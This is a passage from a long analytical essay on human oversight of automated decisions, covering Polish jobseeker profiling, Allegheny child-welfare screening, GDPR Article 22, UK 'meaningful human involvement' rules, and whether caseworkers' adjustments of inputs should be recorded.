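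Staff could also accept a profile and then partly disregard it. The law let job centres offer profile II programmes to people in profile I in exceptional cases. Offices with better results received extra money, some of which went to staff as bonuses, so offices had a reason to train people who would probably have found work anyway. One manager advised counsellors to do this and called it "picking raisins". They could do it without changing anybody's profile, so in a count of overrides these exceptions would look like agreement with the software.

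Interviews like these show that such practices existed, but not how common they were. Niklas describes three groups of staff: some accepted the computer's result, some treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the person. He thinks this depended largely on the office. If nine counsellors in ten belonged to the first group, critics of rubber-stamping would be mostly right about Poland, and the practices the ethnographers found would be exceptions. But the override rate would be almost meaningless if half of the counsellors regularly adjusted their answers.

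### A hotline with faulty scores

The published figures do not show what Polish counsellors did when the software was plainly wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare software, mentioned earlier, let researchers study how officials respond in that situation. In 2016 the county gave the screeners who take its hotline calls the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. When the score is very high, an investigation is the default.

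Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers could work out the correct scores and compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect ones. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green concedes this result in his argument against human oversight.

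The screeners could notice that a score seemed odd for a case without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller and could look at the family's records. This is close to what the ethnographers would predict. It is also much better evidence than an override rate, because the errors came from a malfunction and the researchers could identify them without relying on the screeners' opinions.

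Although screeners were *less likely* to follow a wrong score, they may still have followed many of them. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from the one the tool was designed to produce, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The study shows that screeners could detect a malfunction, but it doesn't show whether they could detect the mistakes of a tool that is working as intended.

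In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions. They estimated that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9 per cent. In interviews, screeners said that they considered the whole situation and allowed for things the tool could not take into account.

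Judges' departures from a score tended to make racial disparities worse in Kentucky and Virginia, whereas the screeners' decisions produced a smaller gap than the algorithm alone would have. The contrast suggests that the effect of discretion on equality depends on the tool and on what the officials know. But the algorithm-only comparison is hypothetical, as county officials pointed out, since the tool was never supposed to decide by itself. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The results on accuracy were more mixed and depended on how Cheng and colleagues measured it. Someone who cares mainly about finding children at risk and someone who cares mainly about sparing families needless investigations could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the screeners had made better decisions.

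For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), an overlapping team led by Anna Kawakami interviewed screeners and watched them work. How much screeners relied on the score depended on what else they knew about the case, what they believed the tool was good at, and what they thought the organisation expected of them. They also knew that the tool predicted whether a child would be taken from home over the next two years, whereas a screener on the telephone mainly wants to know whether the child is safe now. A screener who rejects a high score because the allegation is trivial may therefore agree with the prediction but not think it tells her whether the child is safe now.

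This is a problem for anyone who counts overrides as corrections. The Associated Press reported in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022) that screeners in Pittsburgh disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. That is more than 50 times the 0.58 per cent in the Polish ministry's letter, but it doesn't show that the screeners were that much better at oversight. They had a caller's account to compare with the score, while Polish counsellors had supplied most of the answers behind the scores they reviewed. A high override rate also proves little by itself, as the bail judges' results show.

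### What officials say, and what they leave out

In *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials to find out whether they ignored their algorithmic tools, deferred to them, or combined them with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Combining was the most common, followed by ignoring, and deference was rare. How officials used a tool seemed to depend partly on whether they understood it, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it.

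Snow's interviews are good evidence that officials think of themselves as exercising judgement, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. Hardly anybody tells an interviewer that they do whatever the computer suggests, and the European experiment on hiring and lending also suggests that people are not very good at describing their own reliance. If Snow's officials are typical and describe their work accurately, the critics are criticising the wrong thing.

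In *"We Would Never Write That Down"* (2021), the Danish researcher Anette Petersen and her colleagues describe a job centre where caseworkers used informal classifications to fit unemployed people into the official categories. These involved judgements of a person's character, which caseworkers thought it would be wrong to put in the file. Polish counsellors had the same kind of task when they decided which box suited a homeless man. A model trained on the files would learn the official category but miss the reasoning behind it, as would a researcher auditing the decision.

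In another Danish study, *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Asbjørn Ammitzbøll Flügge and colleagues held a workshop with 35 caseworkers and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers saw AI as valuable when it could support their position, for example by helping them persuade management that a case needed extra resources. This suggests another reason an operator might leave a recommendation unchanged. She may have reached the same view on her own and kept the software's output to show her manager, but the record would look the same as if she had simply obeyed the software.

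### Telling the explanations apart

A low override rate has at least three possible explanations. Operators may obey the software, they may adjust the inputs until its output suits them, or the software may usually be right. Suppose a job centre produces 10,000 profiles and its counsellors change 58, the rate in the ministry's letter. Even if every change corrected an error, the counsellors would have caught 58 per cent of the errors if there were 100, but less than 3 per cent if there were 2,000.

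Other kinds of data would separate the explanations better. The table gives roughly what each of them predicts.

| | When a fault produces wrong outputs | In the entries operators make | When someone independently re-examines cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedience** | Operators accept nearly all of them | Few changes aimed at the result | Many final decisions are wrong |
| **Adjusted inputs** | Operators change entries and try again | Repeated edits, and totals that cluster near a cut-off | Entries often differ from what people say |
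| **Accurate tool** | Operators notice and override more | Few changes aimed at the result | Most final decisions are right |

The third explanation looks weakest in Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) argue in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers adjusted the formula to fit assumptions they had made in advance. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. It therefore seems unlikely that counsellors accepted over 96 per cent of its results because they found it accurate.

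It is harder to say how inaccurate it was. The statute required help to be "appropriate" to a person's needs, and the regulation listed 15 factors without weights, so two experienced counsellors could study the same person for an hour and reasonably choose different profiles. Independent re-examination would work well for clear mistakes, such as an illness nobody entered, but for borderline cases it would mostly measure how much counsellors disagree.

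Counsellors probably deferred to the system in some cases and adjusted the inputs in others. Interviews of four or five minutes left little time for a careful check or an elaborate workaround, so counsellors probably accepted the result most of the time. But adjusting an answer takes a second and avoids the written justification that made an override slow, so a counsellor who was short of time and disagreed with the result had good reason to adjust an answer instead.

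If the old records still exist, researchers could use the cut-offs to estimate how much of this went on. Without steering, there should be no special reason for people to score 59 points rather than 60. If counsellors were keeping people out of profile III, unusually many totals would fall just below the cut-off, and if they were sending people there, unusually many would fall just above it. Economists use this kind of test to detect taxpayers who arrange their income to stay under a threshold. Some totals would be more common than others anyway, because answers were worth fixed numbers of points, so it would be best to compare the pattern before and after the scoring rules became public in 2016. Before then, a counsellor could aim at a profile only by guesswork or by trying different answers. A new cluster next to the cut-off after 2016 would be strong evidence that somebody was aiming for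 a particular profile, but it might not be the counsellor, because by then unemployed people could also look up how answers were scored.

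## Does human involvement make an automated decision legitimate?

Human involvement can make an automated decision lawful, accepted or justified without making it all three. Even a perfect count of the errors reviewers catch would not show whether the resulting decisions are legitimate.

Bank lending shows that one of these senses can apply without another. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes banks that feed credit agencies' scores into their own traffic-light model. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot decide the clear cases. One adviser, René Stephan, remembered parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. He mentioned them to a caseworker, who found their situation understandable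 and told him to process the application manually.

Suppose the light was red because parental benefit had temporarily replaced a salary. The bank could openly make an exception, as Stephan's colleague suggested, or an adviser could quietly enter the couple's usual salaries, which would turn the light green. Both adaptations would get the couple a mortgage.

### When the law counts a person as involved

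Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

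European data protection authorities ask for human involvement that is more than token, by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign its automated decisions. The distinction may matter financially, since *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

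The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, Schufa gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

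*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites this judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger records as establishing a link between human intervention and fairness. *SCHUFA* also shows that a decision can still fall under Article 22 with a human at the end of the process, depending on how much the score influences that person.

How often a lender agrees with the score cannot measure this influence. Two analysts might each agree with it in 95 cases out of 100, one after reading every file and usually reaching the same conclusion, the other by copying the score. The lender could tell them apart by giving each of them 100 test files in which it had secretly replaced a good score with a bad one. If the first analyst refuses five more applicants than she would have with the true scores, and the second refuses 80 more, only the second relies heavily on the score. This test is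 more direct than counting overrides, and it does not require knowing which applicants will repay.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

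The change also made automation easier. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes it as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions as long as they inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

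The Act does not define "meaningful", but under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

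Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in the summer of 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

### What the legal test misses

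The ICO's position on spot checks conflicts with the approach that might catch the most errors. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 claims a month, properly reviewing 1,000 well-chosen claims caught more than three times as many errors as glancing at all of them. On the ICO's reading, the other 9,000 decisions would be solely automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight, in which people review overall performance, monitor for exceptions, and approve individual decisions only when the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable. This recommendation is sensible, but only the last layer looks like meaningful involvement in a particular decision.

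The office could still work this way in Britain if it gave the other 9,000 claimants the safeguards and met the stricter conditions wherever it used health data. That might be better for them than a glance that the office calls a review. If a review counts as meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and the safeguards no longer apply. A claimant then loses this particular right to ask for human review because she is deemed to have had it already, though she may have other rights of appeal. The office therefore has an obvious reason to describe a weak review as a strong one.

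The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding shows how many applicants lost a job or a benefit as a result.

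A reviewer can also meet the legal test and make decisions worse. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, though it says it is not interpreting the law. The ICO's criteria concern what the reviewer can do and whether she does it. A bail judge who reads the report, rejects the score and releases the wrong defendant has still been involved. The ICO's approach seems better for a legal test, because an official often can't know when she decides whether her judgement will improve the result, but it means that lawful involvement is no evidence of accuracy.

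Under the test, the mortgage decision would have meaningful human involvement if a British bank let a caseworker examine the couple's finances and approve the loan. The adviser who enters the old salaries has just as much influence over the outcome, but on the ICO's reading he has only supplied data and the machine has made the decision. He has also given the bank false information. An adaptation can therefore determine the outcome without counting as meaningful human involvement, even when everything in the form is true, as with some of the Polish counsellors' answers.

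Some people fall outside the protections because the software that harms them is too simple. The ICO does not regard a system as making its own decision when it only applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The woman whose back pay was counted as one month's income may be in this position, because a fixed rule harmed her and it is not obvious that applying it involved evaluating anything about her. HIIG notes that most German credit systems also follow fixed if-then rules, though they apply them to scores calculated from personal data.

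The standard also varies with who is deciding. In some cases, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, British police can skip the usual safeguards and postpone human involvement, provided someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A decision by the intelligence services does not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it, apparently even if the official never uses that opportunity.

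### Who answers for the decision

Lawyers often want a human involved so that someone is responsible, since a court cannot hold software liable. Corrêa and colleagues give this as one of three links between oversight and fairness. They also note that the AI Act does not directly settle who is liable when things go wrong.

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein thinks much of the confusion comes from treating oversight as one thing. He distinguishes laws that require a human to serve as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply-chain input. Each role creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, with different consequences for accountability. In his view, organisations use these arrangements to manage competing aims, including compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability.

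A hypothetical bank might have all three roles. A risk analyst who approves or refuses each yellow application is the final decision-maker. The decision is formally hers, so an applicant knows whose reasons to ask for and the bank knows whom to blame. An employee who watches the lending system for faults is a system operator. She is responsible for noticing faults and stopping the system in time, but it would be odd to hold her responsible for the decision on one couple's mortgage, which she may never have seen. The third might be a contractor's employee who checks scanned payslips before the model reads them. The bank buys her judgement much as it buys a credit score. She answers to the contractor, and the applicant doesn't know she exists.

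Each party's responsibility should roughly match its control. The analyst should answer for careless reading, but not for relevant facts the model doesn't show her. The bank should answer for the number of alarms it gives the system operator and for what it does with the contractor's work. Calling someone the final decision-maker but giving her four minutes per file creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that arrangements with a human in the loop can fail in ways the human often cannot control.

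Adaptation can blur these roles. The adviser who changes the salaries makes the final decision without the authority to make it or accountability for it. If the couple default, the bank's records will make it look as if the model approved them on ordinary incomes. If he asks for manual processing instead, the caseworker makes the decision and can explain it.

Goldenfein overstates the evidence when he says that empirical studies "consistently" show that human oversight does not improve system performance. The Allegheny screeners, for example, were less likely to follow scores that a fault had distorted. But his broader complaint, that researchers generalise from highly stylised experiments, applies to much of the evidence on both sides.

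### Whether people accept the decision

People generally say they want a human to take part. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested this in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, using short scenarios about predictive policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. The decisions were left fully to human discretion, fully automated, or based on machine predictions with either heavy or light human involvement. People rated machine predictions with heavy human involvement fairest and fully automated decisions least fair.

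In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two American experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. It seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties could speak or be understood. Differences in expected accuracy also partly explained the ratings in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study.

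This matters because those beliefs may be wrong. If people prefer a human reviewer because they expect fewer mistakes, but the reviewer adds mistakes, their acceptance rests on a misunderstanding. Accuracy figures could not refute their preference, however, if they wanted to deal with another person even at the risk of more errors.

The preference also depends on the task. In two small experiments by Rosanna Nagtegaal, each with just over 100 public employees, participants tended to find an algorithm fairer for simple tasks such as handling travel expenses and a human fairer for complex ones such as performance reviews. A systematic review of 58 studies by Starke and colleagues found that researchers defined and measured fairness in many ways, and that nearly all the evidence came from Western democracies. An average effect of "adding a human" would therefore mean very little. Questionnaire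 ratings are also a poor guide to what people do when they are actually refused something.

These experiments show that people value substantial involvement when researchers tell them it took place, but not that people can recognise it themselves. A claimant sees a letter, perhaps with a name at the bottom, and cannot tell whether its author spent 20 minutes on the file or six seconds. Garfinkel's students found good advice in a counsellor's random answers, which suggests that people may be quite bad at noticing when nobody has considered their case.

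An organisation can exploit this. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They think the phrase now implies safety that most deployed decision systems lack. A sympathetic bank adviser who cannot change a red light is in the same position as the licensing clerk whom Brennan-Marquez and colleagues imagined. Talking to the adviser might make the refusal easier to bear, but it might also persuade the applicant that complaining is pointless.

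Acceptance can also grow without much public argument. Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi studied statistical profiling in France's public employment service, where a disputed tool gradually established itself. They call this "stealth legitimization" in the title of their article. In Poland, by contrast, campaigners and courts forced the government to disclose the scoring rules, and it eventually withdrew the tool. These outcomes do not show that the French tool was better, because staff may stop objecting to a tool when it has proved useful, when someone has made it less threatening, or when they are tired of objecting. Jobseekers may not know that the tool is being used.

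People may accept an automated decision more readily if they can challenge it than if a human reviews it out of their sight. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Waldman and Martin asked people to judge scenarios about companies' algorithms. Notices and impact assessments did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate, but an appeal process could help when the outcome was bad. That benefit largely disappeared if the company had used arbitrary or morally dubious factors. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) reach a related conclusion from legal and media theory in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*. They call oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act an "institutionalized fiction" of human control and would like it to become a way of contesting systems. Their own attempt is an art installation, which may help the public imagine the problem but would not help someone contest a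 decision such as a refused mortgage.

The couple will probably accept either route to their loan. They might even be more satisfied with the hidden one, because it is quicker and takes less effort. Their satisfaction is not evidence about another couple whom the bank refused, or about whether they would still be satisfied if they learned that their mortgage depended on a false entry.

### Considering the particular case

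The best argument for human involvement is that individual justice requires it, whether or not it catches errors or pleases claimants. The computer scientist Reuben Binns makes this argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A predictive system can't do this, because it treats a person according to what happened to others with similar data. Even with more data, it would still sort people into groups, though the groups may be smaller. Individual justice therefore needs someone who can consider the particular person and decide which of their circumstances matter.

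Corrêa and colleagues illustrate a similar idea with a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. By talking to the student, the teacher learns that he or she has an undiagnosed disability or has to look after siblings, and can offer a later deadline or a different kind of test. Corrêa and colleagues call the relevant quality empathy. Empathy probably helps the teacher to ask, but the fact she discovers justifies the later deadline.

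One might object that people generalise too. A caseworker who approves a mortgage for parents on leave relies on a belief that most parents go back to work. A defender of Binns can answer that the caseworker can also ask when this mother is returning, read the employer's letter, and give it more weight than the general pattern. She can even decide that a fact matters although nobody thought of it when designing the form. This claim is weaker than saying that humans judge without generalising, but it is more believable, and it still distinguishes the caseworker from a model with a fixed set of inputs.

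The bank could add a box for the date a parent returns to work. The software could then deal properly with most couples like this one, probably more consistently than the bank's staff. Individual judgement would still be needed for whatever the new form left out. Better forms reduce that need but never remove it entirely.

The equal-treatment objection is harder to answer. A second couple might have the same income, savings and date for returning to work, but their adviser never mentions them to a caseworker, and they are refused. A supporter of individual justice should not defend this, because nobody considered the second couple's circumstances. So far, both principles condemn giving individual attention to some applicants and not to others.

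Individual consideration can lead to inconsistent outcomes when two caseworkers study the same facts and reach different conclusions, so that one couple gets a house and the other does not. Some of this variation is tolerable where reasonable people disagree, and appeals can remove some of the rest. But if outcomes vary as much as they did among the bail judges, "someone considered your case" is not a good enough reason to give the person who loses. It seems fair for that person to prefer a consistent rule to a sincere judgment that depends on who makes it.

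Staff also need to know what the decision is for. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a caseworker who can predict perfectly who will find a job after training. She still cannot choose whom to train unless she knows whether the service aims only to get as many people as possible into work or also to improve the qualifications of a particular group. Without knowing this, she might consider every jobseeker carefully and still give reasons unrelated to the policy.

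Banks give individual consideration only to applicants who get a yellow light. This saves money, but it means the model's output determines who gets a human reviewer. The people who need one most may be those who get a red light because their data look clear but don't reflect their circumstances, such as parents whose low income is about to end. Letting them request a review would help, although HIIG finds that applicants often have little idea why a bank refused them, which makes it hard for them to say what the bank overlooked.

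Binns's argument is therefore convincing when the reviewer can hear from the person, learn something new and act on it, but weak when the reviewer sees only the facts the model has already used. The open exception for the parents meets these conditions, and the bank can extend it to others by telling staff about it. The false salary entry may have been made for equally good reasons, but nobody can examine them, so the second couple cannot ask for the same treatment.

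### What would settle the dispute

No single study could settle whether human involvement makes decisions legitimate, because the dispute is partly about values, but researchers could settle much of the rest. Regulators and courts could start by saying how much influence a score may have before a reviewer "draws strongly" on it, and then ask organisations for the kind of altered-score test described above.

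A useful experiment on acceptance would separate the effect of what reviewers do from the effect of what applicants are told about it. Researchers could hold a competition for small grants, with volunteers who had agreed beforehand that some details might be withheld until the end. They would randomly assign each applicant to a real review or a quick signature, and to a letter that either mentions a human reviewer or does not. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between any two groups in the share who call the decision fair would be about three percentage points. If the letter made a large difference and the review made none, people would be responding to the appearance of involvement. The researchers should then tell all applicants how their applications were handled and ask again, because acceptance that survived this disclosure would be worth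 much more.

To test whether human involvement is justified, an agency could give a random sample of refused applicants an interview with someone who has the power to change the result. It would record how often the interview revealed a fact missing from the file, and how often a second official, working separately with the same facts, reached the same decision. If interviews often revealed such facts and the officials mostly agreed, the equal-treatment objection would be much weaker. If interviews revealed little, or the officials often disagreed, the agency would do better to spend the money on improving its rules and appeals. People could still disagree about how many extra mistakes a personal hearing is worth, but they would know how many there were.

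## Should operators' adjustments be recorded?

A caseworker who changes an entry so that the software approves a claim usually leaves no record that she used her judgement, so nobody can thank her, fix the form that made the change necessary, or object if she got it wrong. A record would let her employer do all of this, but it would also let the employer time her, punish her, or make her adjustment a standard step that colleagues must follow even where it makes no sense.

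Nardi holds that visibility is neither good nor bad in itself, and two of the studies she introduces support opposite conclusions about it. Kristina Westerberg studied home-care managers in Sweden, who relied on informal networks of colleagues for problems the official hierarchy could not handle. A planned computer system was designed to support only the hierarchy. Nobody had suggested that it could support the networks too, and Westerberg thinks they will get no such help until someone makes their work visible. Libby Bishop warns that people sometimes need the freedom not to account for themselves. Small deceptions let them spare one another's feelings and rearrange a schedule around something urgent. When software makes everything explicit, they lose this freedom and become tense.

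Star and Strauss add that changes in industry force people to judge work through longer chains of inference, which may end in purely abstract indicators. A count of edited entries would be such an indicator and, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether the changes were good or bad. High status doesn't protect anyone from such indicators. Nardi reports that Star and Strauss observed American physicians becoming more worried about managed-care insurers' control over their practice.

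### Who describes the work

A record also depends on who makes it and why. In *Making Work Visible*, Suchman (1995) again compares descriptions of work to maps, this time to discuss power. Anyone who describes a job chooses what to leave out, as a mapmaker does, so people who can describe their own work have an advantage over people whose work others describe.

In one of her examples, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Making work visible*, airline ground staff track aircraft to coordinate with one another, and managers use the same tracking to evaluate them. The staff have some leeway to reconcile the timetable with what it takes to get a plane off the ground, but a new tracking system can reduce that leeway. If the system recorded every movement to the second, for example, someone who held a plane for three minutes to let a passenger in a wheelchair board would have to explain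 the delay.

Suchman also describes lawyers who had a naive view of their paralegals' task, which was complicated and required a good deal of interpretation. She attributes this to organisational or social distance. More detail does not necessarily help, because people who watch video of others at work can misread that too, often by favouring the technologists' idea of proper use over what makes sense to the worker. Even a complete log of operators' adjustments could be misread in the same way.

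Her remedy is to base descriptions on knowledge of the work and to let the people involved argue about them. This is sensible, but workers too have an interest in what gets recorded. A caseworker who writes her own record may leave out the workaround she used to get rid of a difficult client. The Danish caseworkers mentioned earlier kept their judgements of people's characters out of the files.

### The nurses' list

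Nurses have had to decide how much of their work to reveal. American hospitals typically charged for nursing as part of the price of a room, and their information systems recorded little of what nurses did. In the late 1980s, nurse researchers at the University of Iowa began the Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard list of what nurses do for patients. The first edition, in 1992, had 336 entries. Each entry has a name, a definition and a set of activities from which the nurse chooses. The list lets hospitals count nursing work, researchers study its effects, and nurses defend their budget against proposed cuts.

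Geoffrey Bowker, Stefan Timmermans and Susan Leigh Star studied how the nurses built the classification and found that it had to balance three aims. *Comparability* means that an entry refers to the same thing in different hospitals. *Visibility* means that work which used to disappear gets onto the list. *Control* concerns how tightly the list restricts nurses. More of one can easily mean less of another. Making an entry more exact makes hospitals easier to compare, but it also gives a nurse less freedom and makes the entry easier to use against her.

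The best example is humour, which the classification includes as an intervention because a nurse may deliberately help a frightened patient see the funny side of something. It is less clear whether a sarcastic remark during a change of dressings counts, or how many minutes of humour a hospital should pay for. If nurses listed every kindness, the list would look silly and managers could turn it into a script, but listing only what they could measure would confirm the old impression that the rest wasn't really work. The classification lets the individual nurse decide whether an unclear case is worth charting.

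Duke's rapid response nurses could use the same compromise. The hospital might record that a nurse consulted a physician about a sepsis alert, which would help justify her post, without recording how she opened the conversation. But a nurse who tactfully waited to discuss four patients in one call would look less productive than a colleague who interrupted the same doctor four times.

The nurses' experience is good evidence that the dilemma is real and that people can manage it deliberately. It is weaker evidence that recognition follows, because a study of how a list was developed can't show whether the list led to more staff or money for anyone. That would require comparing hospitals that adopted the list with similar ones that didn't.

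### When local judgements conflict

Recognition matters mostly to operators. Claimants have a different reason to want a record, which Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star's 1986 article *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* helps to explain. Due process is a legal term for fair procedure. Gerson and Star applied it to offices because any office system contains decisions that somebody made with incomplete knowledge and that people elsewhere have to live with. Since no single viewpoint is complete, an organisation needs a fair way to collect conflicting judgements, weigh them and settle on one, and somebody must be able to reopen the matter later.

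A database can hide disagreements between the people who enter its data. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* gives the hypothetical example of two clerks who enter data into the same large medical database. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out, while the other considers it a routine procedure and records it. Both work conscientiously, but someone who later counts the entries can't tell that the total depends on which clerk handled which records.

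The same thing can happen to a person who appeals. In a hypothetical case, a benefit is open to people who work fewer than 16 hours a week, and the form has one box for hours. A cleaner has worked 10, 20, 12 and 20 hours in the past four weeks. One caseworker would enter the average, 15.5, and the software would approve the claim, while another would enter the latest week's hours, 20, and the software would refuse it. The rules don't cover which figure to enter. The second caseworker handles the claim, the software refuses it, and the cleaner appeals.

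If the appeal body receives only the form, it will see 20 hours, a limit of 16 and a correct refusal. But the caseworker had chosen between two honest ways to count the cleaner's hours before the software ran, and that choice decided the case. To contest it, the cleaner needs to know what the caseworker entered, what she herself had told the caseworker, and that the office had another way of counting. The appeal body needs the power to change the entry as well as the output. A right to have a human check the software's result would hardly help the cleaner, since the software worked correctly.

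Gerson and Star's argument also implies that the office should settle the question for everybody. Even if the cleaner wins, results for others with irregular hours will still depend on which caseworker they get unless the office announces which method it will use and lets people object to it.

A record can hurt claimants, however. If a caseworker bends a clear rule to help someone, the agency can use the record to reverse her decision and demand the money back. People who think the rule is cruel may prefer that nobody writes anything down. It is hard to base a fair procedure on this preference, given the objection that hidden workarounds treat claimants unequally. The caseworker deserves due process too. If her manager accuses her based on a log, she should be able to see it and explain what the claimant told her.

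### Work by the people being judged

The people a system judges often work to make it succeed, as its operators do. In *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work*, Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves (2022) studied a self-service hotel chain in China whose name means roughly "no human service worker". They collected 78 hours of video at three hotels, where Xinzhi Xu also worked as a part-time intern.

The check-in kiosk reads a guest's identity card, then tries to match the guest's face. It instructs the guest to close and open their eyes, shake their head, keep still, and open and close their mouth, and recognition may succeed at any point. Guests prepare for the encounter and try to fix any problems that arise. Greiffenhagen and colleagues call this "self-disciplining work". Bystanders do some of it too, at times controlling their faces or bodies so the kiosk won't recognise them. In effect, the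 hotel has moved part of the receptionist's job to its guests.

These guests had a fairly easy time. They knew the machine was looking at them, many had come partly for the robots, and they could correct a failure on the spot. Someone the police stop because of a hidden camera can't correct the failure that way. Ride-hail drivers are somewhere in between. Some companies ask drivers for a selfie to prove who they are, and block the account if the software can't match it. A driver at night may have to find a street lamp, take off his cap and try again. Nobody pays him for this, and if he fails he loses fares.

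A company that records only final results will mistake this work for the system's accuracy. Suppose a kiosk handles 1,000 guests. It recognises 900 at once, another 90 after they change their position or expression, and never recognises the last ten. The company can truthfully advertise a success rate of 99 per cent. Suppose also that 200 of the guests have darker skin, including 60 of the 90 who had to try again. Only a count of attempts would show that 30 per cent of this group had to adjust, compared with about 4 per cent of everyone else.

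The case for recording people's efforts doesn't by itself justify filming them. Greiffenhagen and colleagues note that data from convenient uses of facial recognition may help build models that others apply elsewhere. A company can count failed attempts without keeping the pictures, and use volunteers to check for differences between groups. The driver's case is harder because the rejected photographs may be his best evidence in an appeal, so he should probably be able to keep copies himself.

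### What to record, and who should see it

Once set up, software can log every version of an entry, with the time and the output it produced, without any work from the operator. An appeal body could then see that a caseworker had tried 20 hours before she settled on 15.5, and engineers might notice that people keep changing the answer to the same badly worded question. But the log would not show why an entry was changed, and a manager could use it to time people. It would also miss adjustments that operators make before they enter anything, as some Polish counsellors did when they chose answers to get a particular profile. If the agency wants reasons for changes, it should also ask about a random sample of unchanged entries, so that leaving an entry alone is not always the easier choice.

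In a sampled review, someone studies a small number of cases closely and talks to the people who handled them. Suppose the 20 caseworkers in an office steer the result in 3 per cent of claims. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about six of these, and the standard error of the estimated share would be 1.2 percentage points. The office could learn from this sample that steering occurs and why. Ten claims per caseworker are far too few to rank them, which is arguably an advantage. However, the review does nothing for claimants whose cases aren't in the sample.

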